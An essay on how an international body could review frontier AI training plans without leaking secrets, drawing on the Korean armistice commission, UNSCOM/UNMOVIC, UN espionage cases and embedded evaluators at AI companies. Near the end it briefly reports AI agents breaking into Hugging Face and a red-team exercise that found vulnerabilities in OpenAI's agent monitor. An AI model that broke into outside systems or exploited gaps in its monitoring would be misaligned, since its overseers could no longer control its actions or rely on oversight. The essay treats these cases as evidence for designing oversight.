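The armistice that stopped the Korean War in July 1953 set up a Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission to check that neither side brought in more troops or weapons. The *Agreement between the Commander-in-Chief, United Nations Command, on the one hand* (1953), in "The World and Japan" Database, defines a neutral nation as one whose combat forces had not fought in Korea. The UN Command, the American-led force that fought for the South, nominated Sweden and Switzerland. The North Korean and Chinese commanders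 nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia, which were Soviet allies but met the definition.

The commission had twenty inspection teams, each with at least four officers, half from each pair of countries. Ten teams watched ports of entry, five in the North and five in the South, and the other ten were available to investigate reported violations. Paragraph 42(c) did not allow the teams to examine the secret designs of any weapon.

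The commission soon stopped working as intended. Jonsson (2006), in *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC*, describes an October 1953 request from the UN Command to look for fighter aircraft that the North had allegedly smuggled in. The Polish and Czechoslovak members at first refused to send a team. When a team reached the airfield, the base commander would not show the flight records. The Czechoslovaks wanted to report that the aircraft had been there during the war, but the Swedes and Swiss refused. The commission had no one to break the tie and sent no joint report.

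Inspectors in the North had to give two hours' notice and could not see original documents. The South imposed similar restrictions from April 1954. American officials also believed that the Polish and Czechoslovak delegations were spying in the South, though one of Jonsson's sources for that charge is a former adviser to the UN Command, which is a reason for some caution. Time called the system a "farce" and blamed the Communist side. It said the teams had "freely ranged" the South, which does not fit the restrictions Jonsson describes. The UN Command ended the inspections in June 1956, less than three years after they began.

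The Swedes and Swiss were under pressure too. They thought the commission was useless and wanted to dissolve it, but they resisted American efforts to make them walk out because leaving would have damaged their relations with China and the Soviet Union.

The example treats State C as neutral because it has no frontier developer, a test almost as weak as the one in the armistice. But C might buy its chips from A and sell most of its exports to B. A better test would consider who supplies a state's chips, who defends it, and where its experts trained. Even then, A and B might not accept the same states as neutral.

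The Korean armistice kept weapon designs from the neutral inspectors, so it offers little evidence on whether neutrals can keep a technical secret. Their commission failed to reach conclusions that both sides would accept. The armistice text in the "The World and Japan" Database allowed individual members to report separately, but treated such reports as "informational only". A body reviewing AI training should give dissenting reviewers more weight than that, because the applicant's rivals will want to know when a neutral reviewer doubted its application.

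### What treaties usually do

Andersson Sundén and colleagues at Uppsala University looked for patterns in a database of 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. They distinguish inspectors sent by the parties themselves from those employed by an institution, either a new one created by the treaty or an existing one. In bilateral treaties, the parties use their own inspectors 95% of the time and an institution's 4.9%. In multilateral treaties, they use an institution's inspectors 47.4% of the time.

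They explain that two states can organise mutual inspection, but hundreds of such arrangements would be hard to coordinate. A neutral secretariat avoids this coordination problem, and states find it harder to dismiss its findings as politically motivated. They conclude that a multilateral AI treaty needs its own inspectorate.

That is a reasonable inference about convenience, but the figures show only what states chose, not whether it worked. One treaty can contain several of the 99 mechanisms, so they are not 99 independent decisions. More than half of the multilateral mechanisms do not use institutional inspectors. Employing inspectors through an institution also does not determine which countries they come from. The IAEA and the OPCW both employ their own inspectors, and states still care about those inspectors' nationality.

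If two rival states, A and B, had nearly all the frontier developers, most inspections under an AI treaty would take place in those two countries, however many other states joined. Rival states have usually relied on their own people to inspect each other, so A and B might want their own nationals on the team even if the other members preferred neutral staff.

### Vetoes and exclusions

The IAEA's designation procedure would let A refuse a particular reviewer from B, but it would also let A refuse C's best reviewer, perhaps because that person was the most likely to find a fault in the capability forecast. A limited veto would be harder to abuse. For example, the reviewing body could propose thirty people and let A strike out ten without giving reasons. This would let A remove the people it feared most without letting it choose the team.

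A ban on nationals of rivals would be simpler. Challenge inspections under the chemical weapons treaty have a similar ban, which excludes nationals of the accusing and accused states. Routine AI reviews involve no accusation, so somebody would have to draw up a permanent list of rivals, and A might list every country that hoped to build frontier models.

If the body also followed the IAEA's practice of never sending inspectors to their own country, then with only two leading powers, a ban on reviewers from rival states would be almost the same as a rule allowing only neutral ones. Suppose the body employed sixty qualified reviewers: thirty from leading power A, eighteen from leading power B and twelve from everywhere else. Nationals of A and B could not review dossiers from either country, so the remaining twelve would have to review every application from both.

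If reviewers came only from states that already hold the secret, they would have little new to report home. The INF inspectors came close to this, since both countries already knew how to build the banned kinds of missile. This approach could suit some items in the dossier. A reviewer from a state with an advanced biodefence programme might learn little from A's data on pathogens, as might one from a state with strong hacking abilities from A's practice tasks in computer security.

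The rule would not help with the unpublished architectural change. If only A's developer has found it, no foreign reviewer qualifies. If B's developers have found it too, A does not know that, and B would have to reveal its own secret to prove that its reviewer was eligible. The rule would also exclude C from the most important parts of the review, leaving the states with the most to gain from frontier AI to judge one another.

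### Are there enough neutral experts?

The companies that train frontier models are concentrated in the United States and China. People probably learn to judge a training plan mainly by working on one, so most of the experience is in those companies. They also employ people from other countries. The US order of June 2026, for example, caused Anthropic more trouble because it employed foreigners. Some citizens of neutral states therefore have the skill, but many of them acquired it in the United States or China.

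The reviewing body would not need many reviewers. If each frontier application took twelve reviewers nine weeks, as long as American audit inspectors spent in Hong Kong, one team could handle about five applications a year and two teams about ten. A group of neutral states might well find twenty-four suitable people. But each team would have to understand chips, training methods, biology and computer security, and a shortage in any one field would delay reviews.

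Institutional inspectors can need fewer staff if they use equipment. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that institutional inspectors use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by the parties. Cameras might replace some visits to count chips, but they would not help anyone judge an unfamiliar architecture.

Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a government without the largest AI industry can recruit people able to test frontier models. It is weaker evidence that neutral states could do the same, since Britain is a close American ally. Testing a running model is also different from judging, before training starts, whether a new method makes the forecast too low.

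Pay is an obstacle to recruiting reviewers. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' salaries at the IAEA and OPCW at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Even the highest inspector salary is only about a quarter of the lowest engineer salary in these ranges. The researchers add that arms-control inspectors have fewer well-paid alternatives in private industry than AI experts do.

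High salaries could solve much of this, because they would be small compared with the cost of a frontier run. The run in the example uses 1.2 billion chip-hours, which would cost $2.4 billion at an assumed price of $2 each. Paying twelve reviewers $3 million each for a year would cost $36 million, or 1.5% of that. Applicants could pay a fee into a common fund, so that no reviewer's salary depended on a particular developer. Governments might find it harder to accept international officials earning many times what their ministers do.

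Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that the OPCW's seven-year limit on service drives out experienced people, and they warn an AI organisation to learn from this. But a reviewing body would still need a steady supply of new people, because somebody who left a laboratory ten years ago may no longer understand how developers train models. Each departing reviewer would have read several developers' secrets, and the likeliest employers would be other developers and governments. A limit on service might therefore do more harm to secrecy in AI than it does at the OPCW.

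Small states may also tire of supplying staff. Sweden first sent 75 people to the Korean commission. In December 1954, according to Jonsson, Sweden's UN ambassador complained that it was hard to keep so many qualified people in a job they could not do. A neutral state's few AI experts might be even harder to spare, and Harack and colleagues suggest that people who examine the most sensitive material might have to live apart from most of society for a time.

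Training more reviewers from neutral states would give them ties to the countries that trained them. If C sent its future reviewers to a laboratory in A for two years, they would learn how frontier training works, but they would also make friends there and might own shares in the company or hope to return. Hiring a C citizen who already worked in that laboratory would have the same drawback. B would have some reason to doubt that either was neutral, even though both were citizens of C. Training C's reviewers in both A and B, using retired models, would be fairer but would teach them less about current methods.

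### Neutral readers and rival checkers

Neutral states have less use for the secrets. A neutral state with few chips and no frontier developer can do little with a better training method except pass it on. But a rival of the developer's home state might offer it money, protection or chips to do so. The rival might also find it easier to recruit one poorly paid official from the neutral state than to place a spy inside the developer. Neutrality makes a leak less likely only if the neutral state values its reputation, and its trade with the developer's home state, more than what the rival can offer.

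Reviewers from the leading AI powers are more likely to have the skill to review frontier training, and their governments are more likely to believe them. If power B's own expert says that rival power A's training run looks safe, B has a good reason to accept the result. If the expert comes from a neutral state, B may suspect that they missed something or wanted to please A. But B's expert also has the strongest reason to give A's model architecture to B's government.

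Different reviewers could meet A's need to trust them with its secrets and its rival B's need to trust their verdict. Neutral reviewers could read the sensitive parts of the dossier while reviewers from rival states checked how they worked. B's reviewers would help write the questions before A applied, and would settle which answers should stop the run. They could count chips, choose which practice tasks the neutral reviewers read, and confirm that those reviewers had answered every question. They would not see the architecture, the data mixture or the security plan. The review could also take place in a neutral state, C. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre in a neutral country that both sides inspect, where nothing normally enters or leaves unless both agree.

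B would still need to test whether C's reviewers were competent. B's experts could write imitation dossiers, based on published methods, and hide ten faults in them. If C's reviewers missed one fault in three on average, their chance of finding all ten would be (2/3)^10, or less than 2%, so a perfect score would be strong evidence that they were better than that. The imitation faults would have to resemble those in real frontier plans. Even then, a good score would show only that the reviewers could find faults, not that they would report any they found in A's dossier.

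To guard against favouritism, A and B could each nominate one of the neutral readers. This resembles the Korean arrangement, but a deadlock in Korea helped whichever side had something to hide, because the inspection did not happen or produced no joint report. If a training run needed consent to start, a deadlock would block it. Each power's nominee could then hold up the other's developer by objecting to everything. The power that was behind would have less to lose, since the stalemate would stop its rival from pulling further ahead.

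The two nominees could choose a third reader and decide by majority, as many commercial arbitrators do. A and B would then have to agree on only one or two people they both considered skilled and independent, which is much easier than finding a whole inspectorate they both trust.

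## Can reviewers be made independent of their home governments?

A and B might agree on a reviewer whom both consider independent, but that person would still be a citizen of some country, usually with relatives there and a career to go back to. A reviewing body can do a good deal to protect a reviewer who wants to refuse a request from their home government, but much less to stop one who wants to help.

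### Article 100

Reviewers would owe the same duty of independence that UN staff already owe. Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids staff to "seek or receive instructions" from any government, and in it member states promise not to try to influence them. The chemical weapons treaty puts almost the same duty on the OPCW's staff.

The duty is hardest to keep under secondment, in which a government lends an official to an international organisation and expects them back. Vladimir Yakimetz, a Soviet citizen, joined the UN in 1977 as a reviser of Russian translations. His last contract, which ran until 26 December 1983, described him as on secondment from the Soviet government. On 8 February 1983, a senior UN official told Yakimetz that he intended to request an extension of the contract. Yakimetz applied for asylum in the United States the next day and resigned from his Soviet posts the day after.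 The UN let his contract lapse. According to a United Nations case summary (1987), the Secretary-General's executive assistant told the New York Times that an extension needed Soviet consent and that the Soviets had refused.

Yakimetz lost before the UN's staff tribunal, which held that renewing a secondment contract required the lending government's consent. The Secretary-General could have offered him a career appointment without that consent, but did not have to. In 1987 the International Court of Justice let the judgment stand, deciding by eleven votes to three that the tribunal had made no error about the Charter. In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Schwebel*, Schwebel (1987) disagreed on this point, which he called the essential question.

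A seconded official who breaks with the home government can lawfully lose the job, though the ruling did not give governments a veto over their citizens' UN careers. Yakimetz also complained that a government had put pressure on the Secretary-General. The Court saw no evidence of this and added that, even with evidence, the tribunal could not properly have ruled on a member state's conduct. A reviewer under pressure from B would therefore need another place to complain.

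Governments can also pressure officials by threatening their jobs. The OPCW's member states had renewed the appointment of its Director-General, José Bustani of Brazil, by acclamation until May 2005. In March 2002 the United States proposed a motion of no confidence in him at the OPCW's Executive Council. The motion won 17 votes to 5, with 18 abstentions, but fell short of the two-thirds majority it needed. The United States then called for a special conference of all the member states, which dismissed him on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions.

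Bustani complained to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears OPCW staff disputes. Its *Judgment No. 2232* of 2003 found the dismissal unlawful and rejected the OPCW's argument that this was a political decision the tribunal could not review. The judges reasoned that if member states could remove an official whenever they liked, officials would be open to political pressure. Grave misconduct might justify early dismissal, they said, but only after a fair hearing before an independent body.

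The judges awarded Bustani his pay for the rest of his term, €50,000 for moral injury and €5,000 in costs. He had not asked for his job back. The OPCW paid the compensation, and he stayed out of office, as the states that opposed him had wanted. A state could have an awkward AI reviewer removed in the same way, since a few years' salary is very little compared with the cost of a frontier training run. A treaty should therefore keep a reviewer in post until an independent panel has heard the case.

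### Soviet officials at the UN

In the mid-1980s about 800 Soviet citizens worked for the UN and its agencies, including 69 at the IAEA. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Soviet Presence in the U.N. Secretariat* (1985), which US intelligence agencies prepared, describes how Moscow controlled them:

- Moscow nominated the candidates. The KGB, the Soviet security service, investigated their backgrounds, and the Communist Party's Central Committee approved them.
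- The local Soviet mission supervised their work and reported on their performance and loyalty.
- Employees handed their whole UN salary to the mission, which paid them what a Soviet diplomat of the same rank earned plus 10%. The Soviet Union made about $20 million a year from this, or $25,000 per employee.
- They had to report every contact with a foreigner and help the KGB whenever it asked.

The committee also estimates that a quarter of the Soviets in the UN Secretariat were intelligence officers. This is an allegation by the KGB's opponents, given without the evidence needed to check it, but the individual cases are more specific. Anatoliy Andreyev, a UN librarian, befriended a civilian employee of the US military at a conference in 1973 and swapped unclassified documents with him for a year. He then offered money for classified ones, and left the country after a quiet protest. Kirill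 Chekotillo toured American research institutes posing as a German who worked on the law of the sea. He resigned and returned to Moscow when the United States complained to the Secretary-General. The departures give these accounts some support, but the committee does not report that either man stood trial.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence said that Soviet staff at the IAEA used posts in libraries and research offices to gain access to Western equipment, publications and databases. The committee did not accuse any inspector of passing on a plant's secrets, which is consistent with the IAEA's clean record.

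American politicians responded by trying to restrict where Soviet UN staff could travel. According to the Los Angeles Times' *200 Soviets on U.N. Staff Are Spies, Report to Say* (1985), the UN would consider such limits a violation of a 1947 agreement. Congress passed them anyway, and the State Department ordered the Soviet mission to shrink from 275 people to 170, as the Heritage Foundation's *Soviet Espionage at the United Nations* reports. Travel limits might have kept Chekotillo away from the research institutes, but they would not help against a reviewer whose job is to read the example dossier.

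### The inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to rid Iraq of chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM depended on governments for equipment and for most of its inspectors, who stayed on their governments' payrolls. In early 1999, the press reported two ways in which American intelligence agencies had used UNSCOM's inspections. The evidence for one is much stronger than for the other.

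UNSCOM's leaders knew about the first operation, in which UNSCOM used commercial scanners to listen to Iraqi security units coordinating the hiding of weapons by radio. Gellman (1999) reported in the Washington Post on 6 January that UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan had evidence he considered convincing that the inspectors had helped American efforts to undermine the Iraqi regime. Gellman's sources may have had a motive, since Time reported that American officials suspected Annan's staff of leaking the story to end UNSCOM. But the US government confirmed the eavesdropping that month. One official described any intelligence unrelated to banned weapons as a windfall.

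A second article by Gellman (1999), on 2 March, described an operation that UNSCOM had not authorised. UNSCOM had cameras and other monitoring equipment at more than 300 Iraqi sites, and its inspectors used to drive out to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, it began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. According to Gellman's sources, the American technicians who built the stations were intelligence operatives. They hid antennas inside to intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops, which had little to do with UNSCOM's work.

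These sources said the CIA told UNSCOM's American deputy chairman but not its two successive leaders, a Swede and an Australian. UNSCOM's director of operations, an American air force colonel, clashed repeatedly with the chief engineer, who told the commission very little about his work. Washington eventually recalled the colonel.

Gellman relied on classified documents and anonymous sources. Rolf Ekeus, the Swede, did not believe the story, because Iraqi technicians were always taking the stations apart and should have found the antennas. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* reports that a White House spokesman said everything the United States did was meant to support UNSCOM, but would not discuss whether it had withheld information from UNSCOM. The second operation therefore remains a detailed allegation.

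If Gellman's sources were right, American officials considered the risk of discrediting international inspection but went ahead because the stakes in Iraq were high and discovery seemed unlikely. A government with a reviewer inside a rival's AI laboratory could easily reason the same way.

Routine debriefing matters more for AI review than covert spying. In January 1999 a senior American official denied that the United States had put agents on UN teams. The official said that everyone it sent had worked for UNSCOM, but that "afterwards, of course," they were debriefed. B's government could likewise invite its reviewer to talk about a completed assignment, with no need for a hidden antenna or a trained spy, and the reviewer might reveal the unpublished architectural change in the first ten minutes.

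UNSCOM had already left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq refused to let it return, so the spying reports did not end the inspections. But the reports supported what Iraq had claimed for years, and Arms Control Today wrote that they might have "fatally undermined" UNSCOM's credibility. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced it with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC).

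### What UNMOVIC changed

Hans Blix, UNMOVIC's chairman, wanted to stop borrowing experts from governments. His organisational plan (United Nations, 2000) made most inspectors UN employees, bound by Article 100 of the UN Charter not to take instructions from any government. Blix (2000) explained in *The Role of International Monitoring, Inspection and Verification* that 0.8% of Iraq's oil revenue paid for this, so UNMOVIC did not depend on gifts. UNMOVIC also dropped the post of deputy chairman, which an American had always held (Los Angeles Times, 2000).

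| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Governments lent most of the staff | The UN hired staff, and former UNSCOM inspectors had to compete for posts |
| Pay | Mostly from the lending governments | From the UN |
| Experts on a government's payroll | The usual arrangement | Only in special circumstances, with the chairman's approval |
| Equipment | Contributed by governments | Bought on the market, with gifts allowed |
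| Intelligence | The United States also collected for itself | Governments could give information but get none back |
| Eavesdropping | Yes | None |

UNMOVIC also trained its own inspectors. The Acronym Institute reported plans for a six-week course for core staff in the summer of 2000. It was to cover weapons technology, civilian industry, monitoring methods and safety, as well as Iraqi sensitivities and how to handle a confrontation. The reported topics did not include how to recognise a recruitment attempt.

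These reforms reduced governments' direct control over inspectors. Washington could recall a colonel it had lent to UNSCOM, but not an UNMOVIC employee. The reforms could not stop inspectors from voluntarily talking to their home governments. As inspectors returned to Baghdad, Blix said he could not rule out spies on his team and would remove any he found, according to a Reuters report quoted by the Institute for Public Accuracy.

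A reviewing body should copy UNMOVIC's rules on hiring and pay but ban secondment more strictly. UNMOVIC could make exceptions for experts whom governments paid. In AI review, where experts are scarce, governments would offer many such people, and they could soon make up much of the staff.

### Who would vet the reviewers?

Governments usually investigate their own officials before trusting them with secrets, using police files, tax records and a security service. An international body has none of these, so it would naturally ask a reviewer's home government for a security clearance. But if the reviewer comes from B, the home government is the one A fears, and a clearance from B would show only that B trusts the reviewer.

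In the Soviet case, the UN received forged personal histories through its own Moscow office. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported that the KGB staffed the office, which processed applications, and invented backgrounds for its own officers.

The first of three main alternatives is vetting by the host state, A. A has every reason to investigate B's reviewer thoroughly but would have trouble getting reliable records from inside B. A's intelligence service could also use the interviews to recruit the reviewer, or to find an embarrassing secret to use later. Vetting would also give A another way to veto a demanding reviewer.

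Several states could share the vetting instead. One might know about a reviewer's years at a foreign university, and another about a company the reviewer owns. The body could require two states to object independently, with written reasons, before it rejected anyone, which would make it harder for a single state to abuse the process. But allies could still agree to object together, and shared vetting would spread the reviewer's personal details among several intelligence services.

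The third possibility is for the body to do its own vetting, through interviews, references and regular financial disclosure. Disclosure would have exposed the Soviet salary scheme, because bank statements would have shown each employee's pay leaving the account. It might also catch a reviewer from C who was taking bribes from B, but not one who spied out of loyalty and took no money. The body would need to protect the files well, since the KGB wanted access to UN personnel records partly to learn which employees had money troubles.

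Even good vetting would flag honest people. Suppose, for illustration, that 3 of the body's 60 reviewers are spies, and that vetting catches two-thirds of spies but wrongly flags one honest person in ten. It would flag about eight people, six of them innocent, and miss one spy. When spies are rare, even a low error rate can flag more honest people than spies. A body short of experts could not afford to dismiss everyone flagged, but it could move them to work that involves no secrets.

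The body should probably decide for itself whether to accept a reviewer, using its own checks and information from several states. The reviewer's home government could confirm their identity and employment history, but its approval should not affect the decision.

The body should also limit what reviewers do after they leave. It could bar them from working for a government or an AI developer for two years and pay them half their salary in the meantime, which would cost as much as one more year of full pay. The rule would stop B from offering its reviewer a good job next month in return for information. But the reviewer could still pass on secrets by phone, and a training method might still be valuable after two years.

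### A reviewer who wants to refuse

B's intelligence service could pressure even an honest reviewer from B to hand over the architecture. B's law might require her to help, and her parents might live there. Article 100 requires her to refuse, but it doesn't protect her or her parents if she does. The Soviet employees whom the Senate committee described had to help the KGB whether or not they wanted to.

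The treaty could require every member state to exempt reviewers, in its own law, from any duty to assist its intelligence services. A reviewer's home government could still secretly ask her for help, but the request would violate the treaty and she would have legal grounds to refuse. She could also complain to an independent panel that, unlike the UN's staff tribunal in the Yakimetz case, had the power to hear cases against governments.

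She would also need a life outside B. The body could bring her partner and children to its headquarters and get the host country to promise them permanent residence. Her job should continue if B cancels her passport. Otherwise, she could lose it, as Yakimetz did after breaking with his government. None of this would protect her parents, and a government willing to threaten them could still control her.

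For that reason, reviewers should also be able to avoid a confrontation. The body could choose each dossier's readers by lot shortly before the review, leaving B little time to prepare an approach. It could also let any reviewer leave a case without explanation, and move some reviewers off cases at random. A reviewer under pressure from B could then ask to be moved and truthfully tell B that she no longer had access, and B could not tell whether she had asked. This works only if she asks before reading the secret.

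### A reviewer who wants to help

Immunity looks like the main obstacle to punishing a reviewer who willingly spies. It should cover only official work, which plainly doesn't include passing one state's secrets to another, but the reviewer could leave the country before the body agreed that the act wasn't official or waived the immunity. The treaty could require the body to decide within days and let the accusing state ask for the reviewer's passport in the meantime.

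Host states can also expel the official. In a 1987 case about the expulsion of an international organisation's employee from Geneva, Switzerland's Federal Tribunal held that such officials remain subject to ordinary law unless a special rule or agreement exempts them. Expulsion keeps the spy out of later reviews, but the spy returns home with the secret, to a government that has little reason to prosecute. Removing immunity altogether would therefore do little to deter B's loyal agents.

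Punishment is a more credible threat against a reviewer who spies for money than against one who spies for their home government. A reviewer who sells a secret to another country may want to keep living in their own, where the government has reason to prosecute them to protect its reputation. Financial disclosure also works best against reviewers who spy for money.

To deter a loyal agent, the treaty would have to deter the government behind the agent. If an independent panel found that B had used a reviewer to obtain secrets, B could lose its right to nominate reviewers, and other members could stop selling it chips. The penalty would have to be severe because the chance of proving a theft is so small. If a stolen method halved the cost of B's next $2.4 billion training run, B would save $1.2 billion on that run alone. If the panel could prove one theft in ten, the penalty would have to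 cost B more than $12 billion to outweigh that gain on average. Members might be unwilling to impose such a penalty based on evidence that came mostly from A's intelligence services.

An oath of independence would add almost no protection. The Soviet officials at the UN who answered to the KGB had all sworn, as UN rules required, to take no instructions from any government. Since the body cannot reliably identify or deter reviewers who work for their home governments, it has to limit what any single reviewer can read and take away.

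## What can a secure reading room protect?

The usual way to stop reviewers from taking documents away is to have them read in a secure room, where they cannot copy or remove anything. Such a room would protect the example developer's model very well, because nobody can memorise a trillion numbers. It would do little to protect the unpublished change to the architecture, which a reviewer could understand in an afternoon and describe to others from memory.

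### From arrival to departure

The French developer Mistral shared a model with a few other firms, and in January 2024 an employee of one of them leaked it. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish use this case to argue that auditors should examine AI models in the kind of secure facility that intelligence agencies and the nuclear industry use. There, auditors can have full access to a model and still find it hard to get data out. Developers could instead let auditors only send questions to a model, but the three researchers consider such audits too shallow.

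If reviewers read the example dossier in such a facility, a visit might go like this:

1. Reviewers hand over their phones and bags at the door. The walls block sound and radio signals, and guards regularly search the room for devices that somebody has left behind.
2. Each reviewer logs in under their own name. They read documents on a machine with no network connection. To test a checkpoint, they use a terminal that connects only to the developer's computers and has no printer or USB port.
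3. The machines record every file a reviewer opens and every search. Security staff look for odd patterns, such as a reviewer who returns to the same page of code five days running.
4. An observer from the developer watches for copying, but sits too far away to read notes or overhear discussions.
5. Reviewers write in numbered notebooks, which go into a safe each night.
6. Before a page of notes leaves the room, the observer and an official of the reviewing body read it and strike out secrets. A neutral official settles disagreements.
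7. The body destroys the notes and wipes the machines once the time for appeals has passed. The developer keeps a sealed copy of the dossier in case anyone later challenges the decision.

The searches, shielding and stripped-down terminals come from Volkov and colleagues. The search log could also leak the reviewers' concerns to the developer. A developer who saw that reviewers kept searching for one pathogen would know what worried them and could prepare an answer or hide something. The body should therefore show the developer which reviewers opened which files, but withhold the search terms until it has reached a decision.

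Working in a secure room is slow. Volkov and colleagues don't estimate the slowdown, but ask whether it would reduce an auditor's productivity by 20%, by half or by a factor of ten. American audit inspectors needed nine weeks in Hong Kong. A review of that length would take 18 weeks at half speed and 90 weeks at a tenth, by which time rivals might have trained a model as good as the one under review.

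If developers kept their dossiers in reading rooms on their own premises, the reviewing body would have fewer secrets on its own computers. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models, restricts which programs can run on its machines and which researchers can read a given model's transcripts (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026). Attackers still stole a key to some public models in 2026 and later probed METR's systems, according to its *Updates*, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A reviewing body would attract more capable attackers, but with the dossiers elsewhere, they would find much less at its headquarters.

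### Aircraft, patents and Huawei

The World Trade Organization (WTO) used a reading room in the disputes over subsidies to Airbus and Boeing, where the evidence included commercial figures that would have been useful to the rival manufacturer. The WTO put the figures whose disclosure would do the most damage in a class called highly sensitive business information. During the appeals, officials kept this material in a safe in a designated room, where no computer had a network connection. The appeal judges and their staff could take handwritten notes out of the room but not off the secretariat's premises, and had to destroy them afterwards.

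That protection suits long tables of figures, which lose much of their value if a reader remembers them only roughly. The readers also weren't building aircraft themselves. But a reviewer from B would be reading something short enough to remember, for a body that includes a government that trains its own models.

In American patent suits, one company's experts often read another company's source code. The federal court for northern California publishes a model order for these cases. Under the order, experts read the code in a locked room, on a computer without internet access, and can ask for paper copies only of the short passages they need for the case. The code's owner may watch, but only to prevent copying.

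Courts also recognize that experts remember what they read. Under the model order, a judge can bar anyone who has seen the secrets from helping to write patents in the same field until two years after the case ends. This is narrower than a ban on working for competitors, and it works partly because the judge can punish an expert who disobeys. A judge in A could not punish a reviewer who had gone home to B.

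Britain's arrangement with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, is a closer precedent because it crossed a political divide. In 2010 Huawei opened a centre in Banbury where staff with British security clearance examined the code in equipment for British networks. Huawei owned the centre and employed the staff, but a foreign government had to vet them. Huawei had good reason to accept this because it wanted British customers.

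The Banbury staff could examine Huawei's code for years, but in 2018 the centre's oversight board reported that the staff could not be sure it was the code running in the equipment. AI reviewers would have the same problem, because the architecture they were shown might not be the one the developer intends to train. They could not find out by making the room more secure or by reading more carefully.

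### The ArcSight review

In 2017 Reuters revealed that a Russian company working for a Russian defence agency had examined the source code of ArcSight, a product the Pentagon used to detect attacks on its networks. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owned ArcSight at the time of the review, had agreed to it to sell the product to Russian public bodies. It said the reviewers had worked under supervision at one of its sites outside Russia and could not take any code away.

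Even if these precautions fully protected the code, a reviewer who noticed a flaw could have described it in a sentence. A flaw in software that detects intruders would be very useful to an intelligence service. No public evidence links the review to an attack, although an attacker would have had strong reason to keep the connection secret.

Congress responded in 2018 with a law that requires suppliers to tell the Defense Department when they have let foreign governments review their code. The department can then look for flaws or change products, but the notice comes after the review and cannot undo what the reviewers learned. In the AI case, A's armed forces might use the developer's earlier models, so A would want to know in advance who was going to read the security plan.

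Reviewers of AI training would often learn about weaknesses, because finding them is part of the job. METR's *Updates* describes an exercise in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A reviewer who found a vulnerability in the example developer's security plan could take that knowledge out of any reading room.

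### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies have recently begun to admit outsiders on very different terms. An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with access close to an employee's, and can watch a model being developed and question the people training it. In September 2026 there were still no standards for what these evaluators should see, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

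Reuters reported that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk-assessment teams. They may not see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, apparently an earlier account of the same announcement, describes these as limits on what METR may publish and mentions only "certain" architecture details. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, supports the reading that access itself is restricted. He reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, and shares it case by case after internal approval.

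Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training information among the things too commercially sensitive to publish, and presents giving evaluators access as the alternative. Anthropic therefore seems more willing to show METR something like the first row of the example dossier than the second.

The company is developing three tiers of access:

- Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report on these terms, and Anthropic may widen its access afterwards.
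- Those in the middle tier receive more information and have more freedom to publish.
- The highest tier, which METR has, adds access like an employee's.

A reviewing body could increase reviewers' access gradually. New reviewers might start with dossiers for retired models, then read the less sensitive rows of a current model's dossier. This would show whether they followed the rules, but it wouldn't expose a spy who obeyed them while waiting for access to more sensitive material.

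Anthropic and OpenAI also worry that evaluators could take secrets to competitors. Reuters reported that the measures under discussion include having company employees watch embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Boero adds that a barrier separates METR's team at Anthropic from the rest of METR. This barrier became more important in November, when METR agreed to work at OpenAI as well. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction. It also suggests letting only part of an audit team see certain information, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement.

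OpenAI's terms differ from Anthropic's. On 16 November it signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They may receive checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on the assessment, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI may therefore be showing outsiders some material that Anthropic withholds.

In other ways OpenAI's evaluators get less. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September to match Anthropic's employee-level access. The commentator thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fall well short of this because the projects are brief, evaluators cannot read the company's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. Apollo's team of six will stay for four months, and Transluce's first project lasts six weeks.

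Those limits matter because evaluators often learn what to ask for by talking to staff. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. thezvi expects the dismissals to discourage others from talking, whether or not they were justified. A treaty could make staff less afraid to talk by protecting those who answer reviewers' questions truthfully.

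Evaluators also depend on the company to give them the right evidence. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, METR and Redwood went to OpenAI to investigate. They planned to stay two days but needed six, spread over three visits. OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the investigators had pointed out gaps. If they had been using a reading room that closed after one visit, they would have worked from the incomplete set.

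These companies chose their evaluators and could negotiate with them. A developer under review by an international body could do neither, and would have more reason to withhold information. If Anthropic hesitates to show its architecture to an American nonprofit that also works for competitors, it would be even less willing to show it to a reviewer from a rival state. But the reviewing body could not accept Anthropic's solution, because the body might then have to approve a run without seeing the change that made the capability forecast too low.

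### What fits in a reviewer's head

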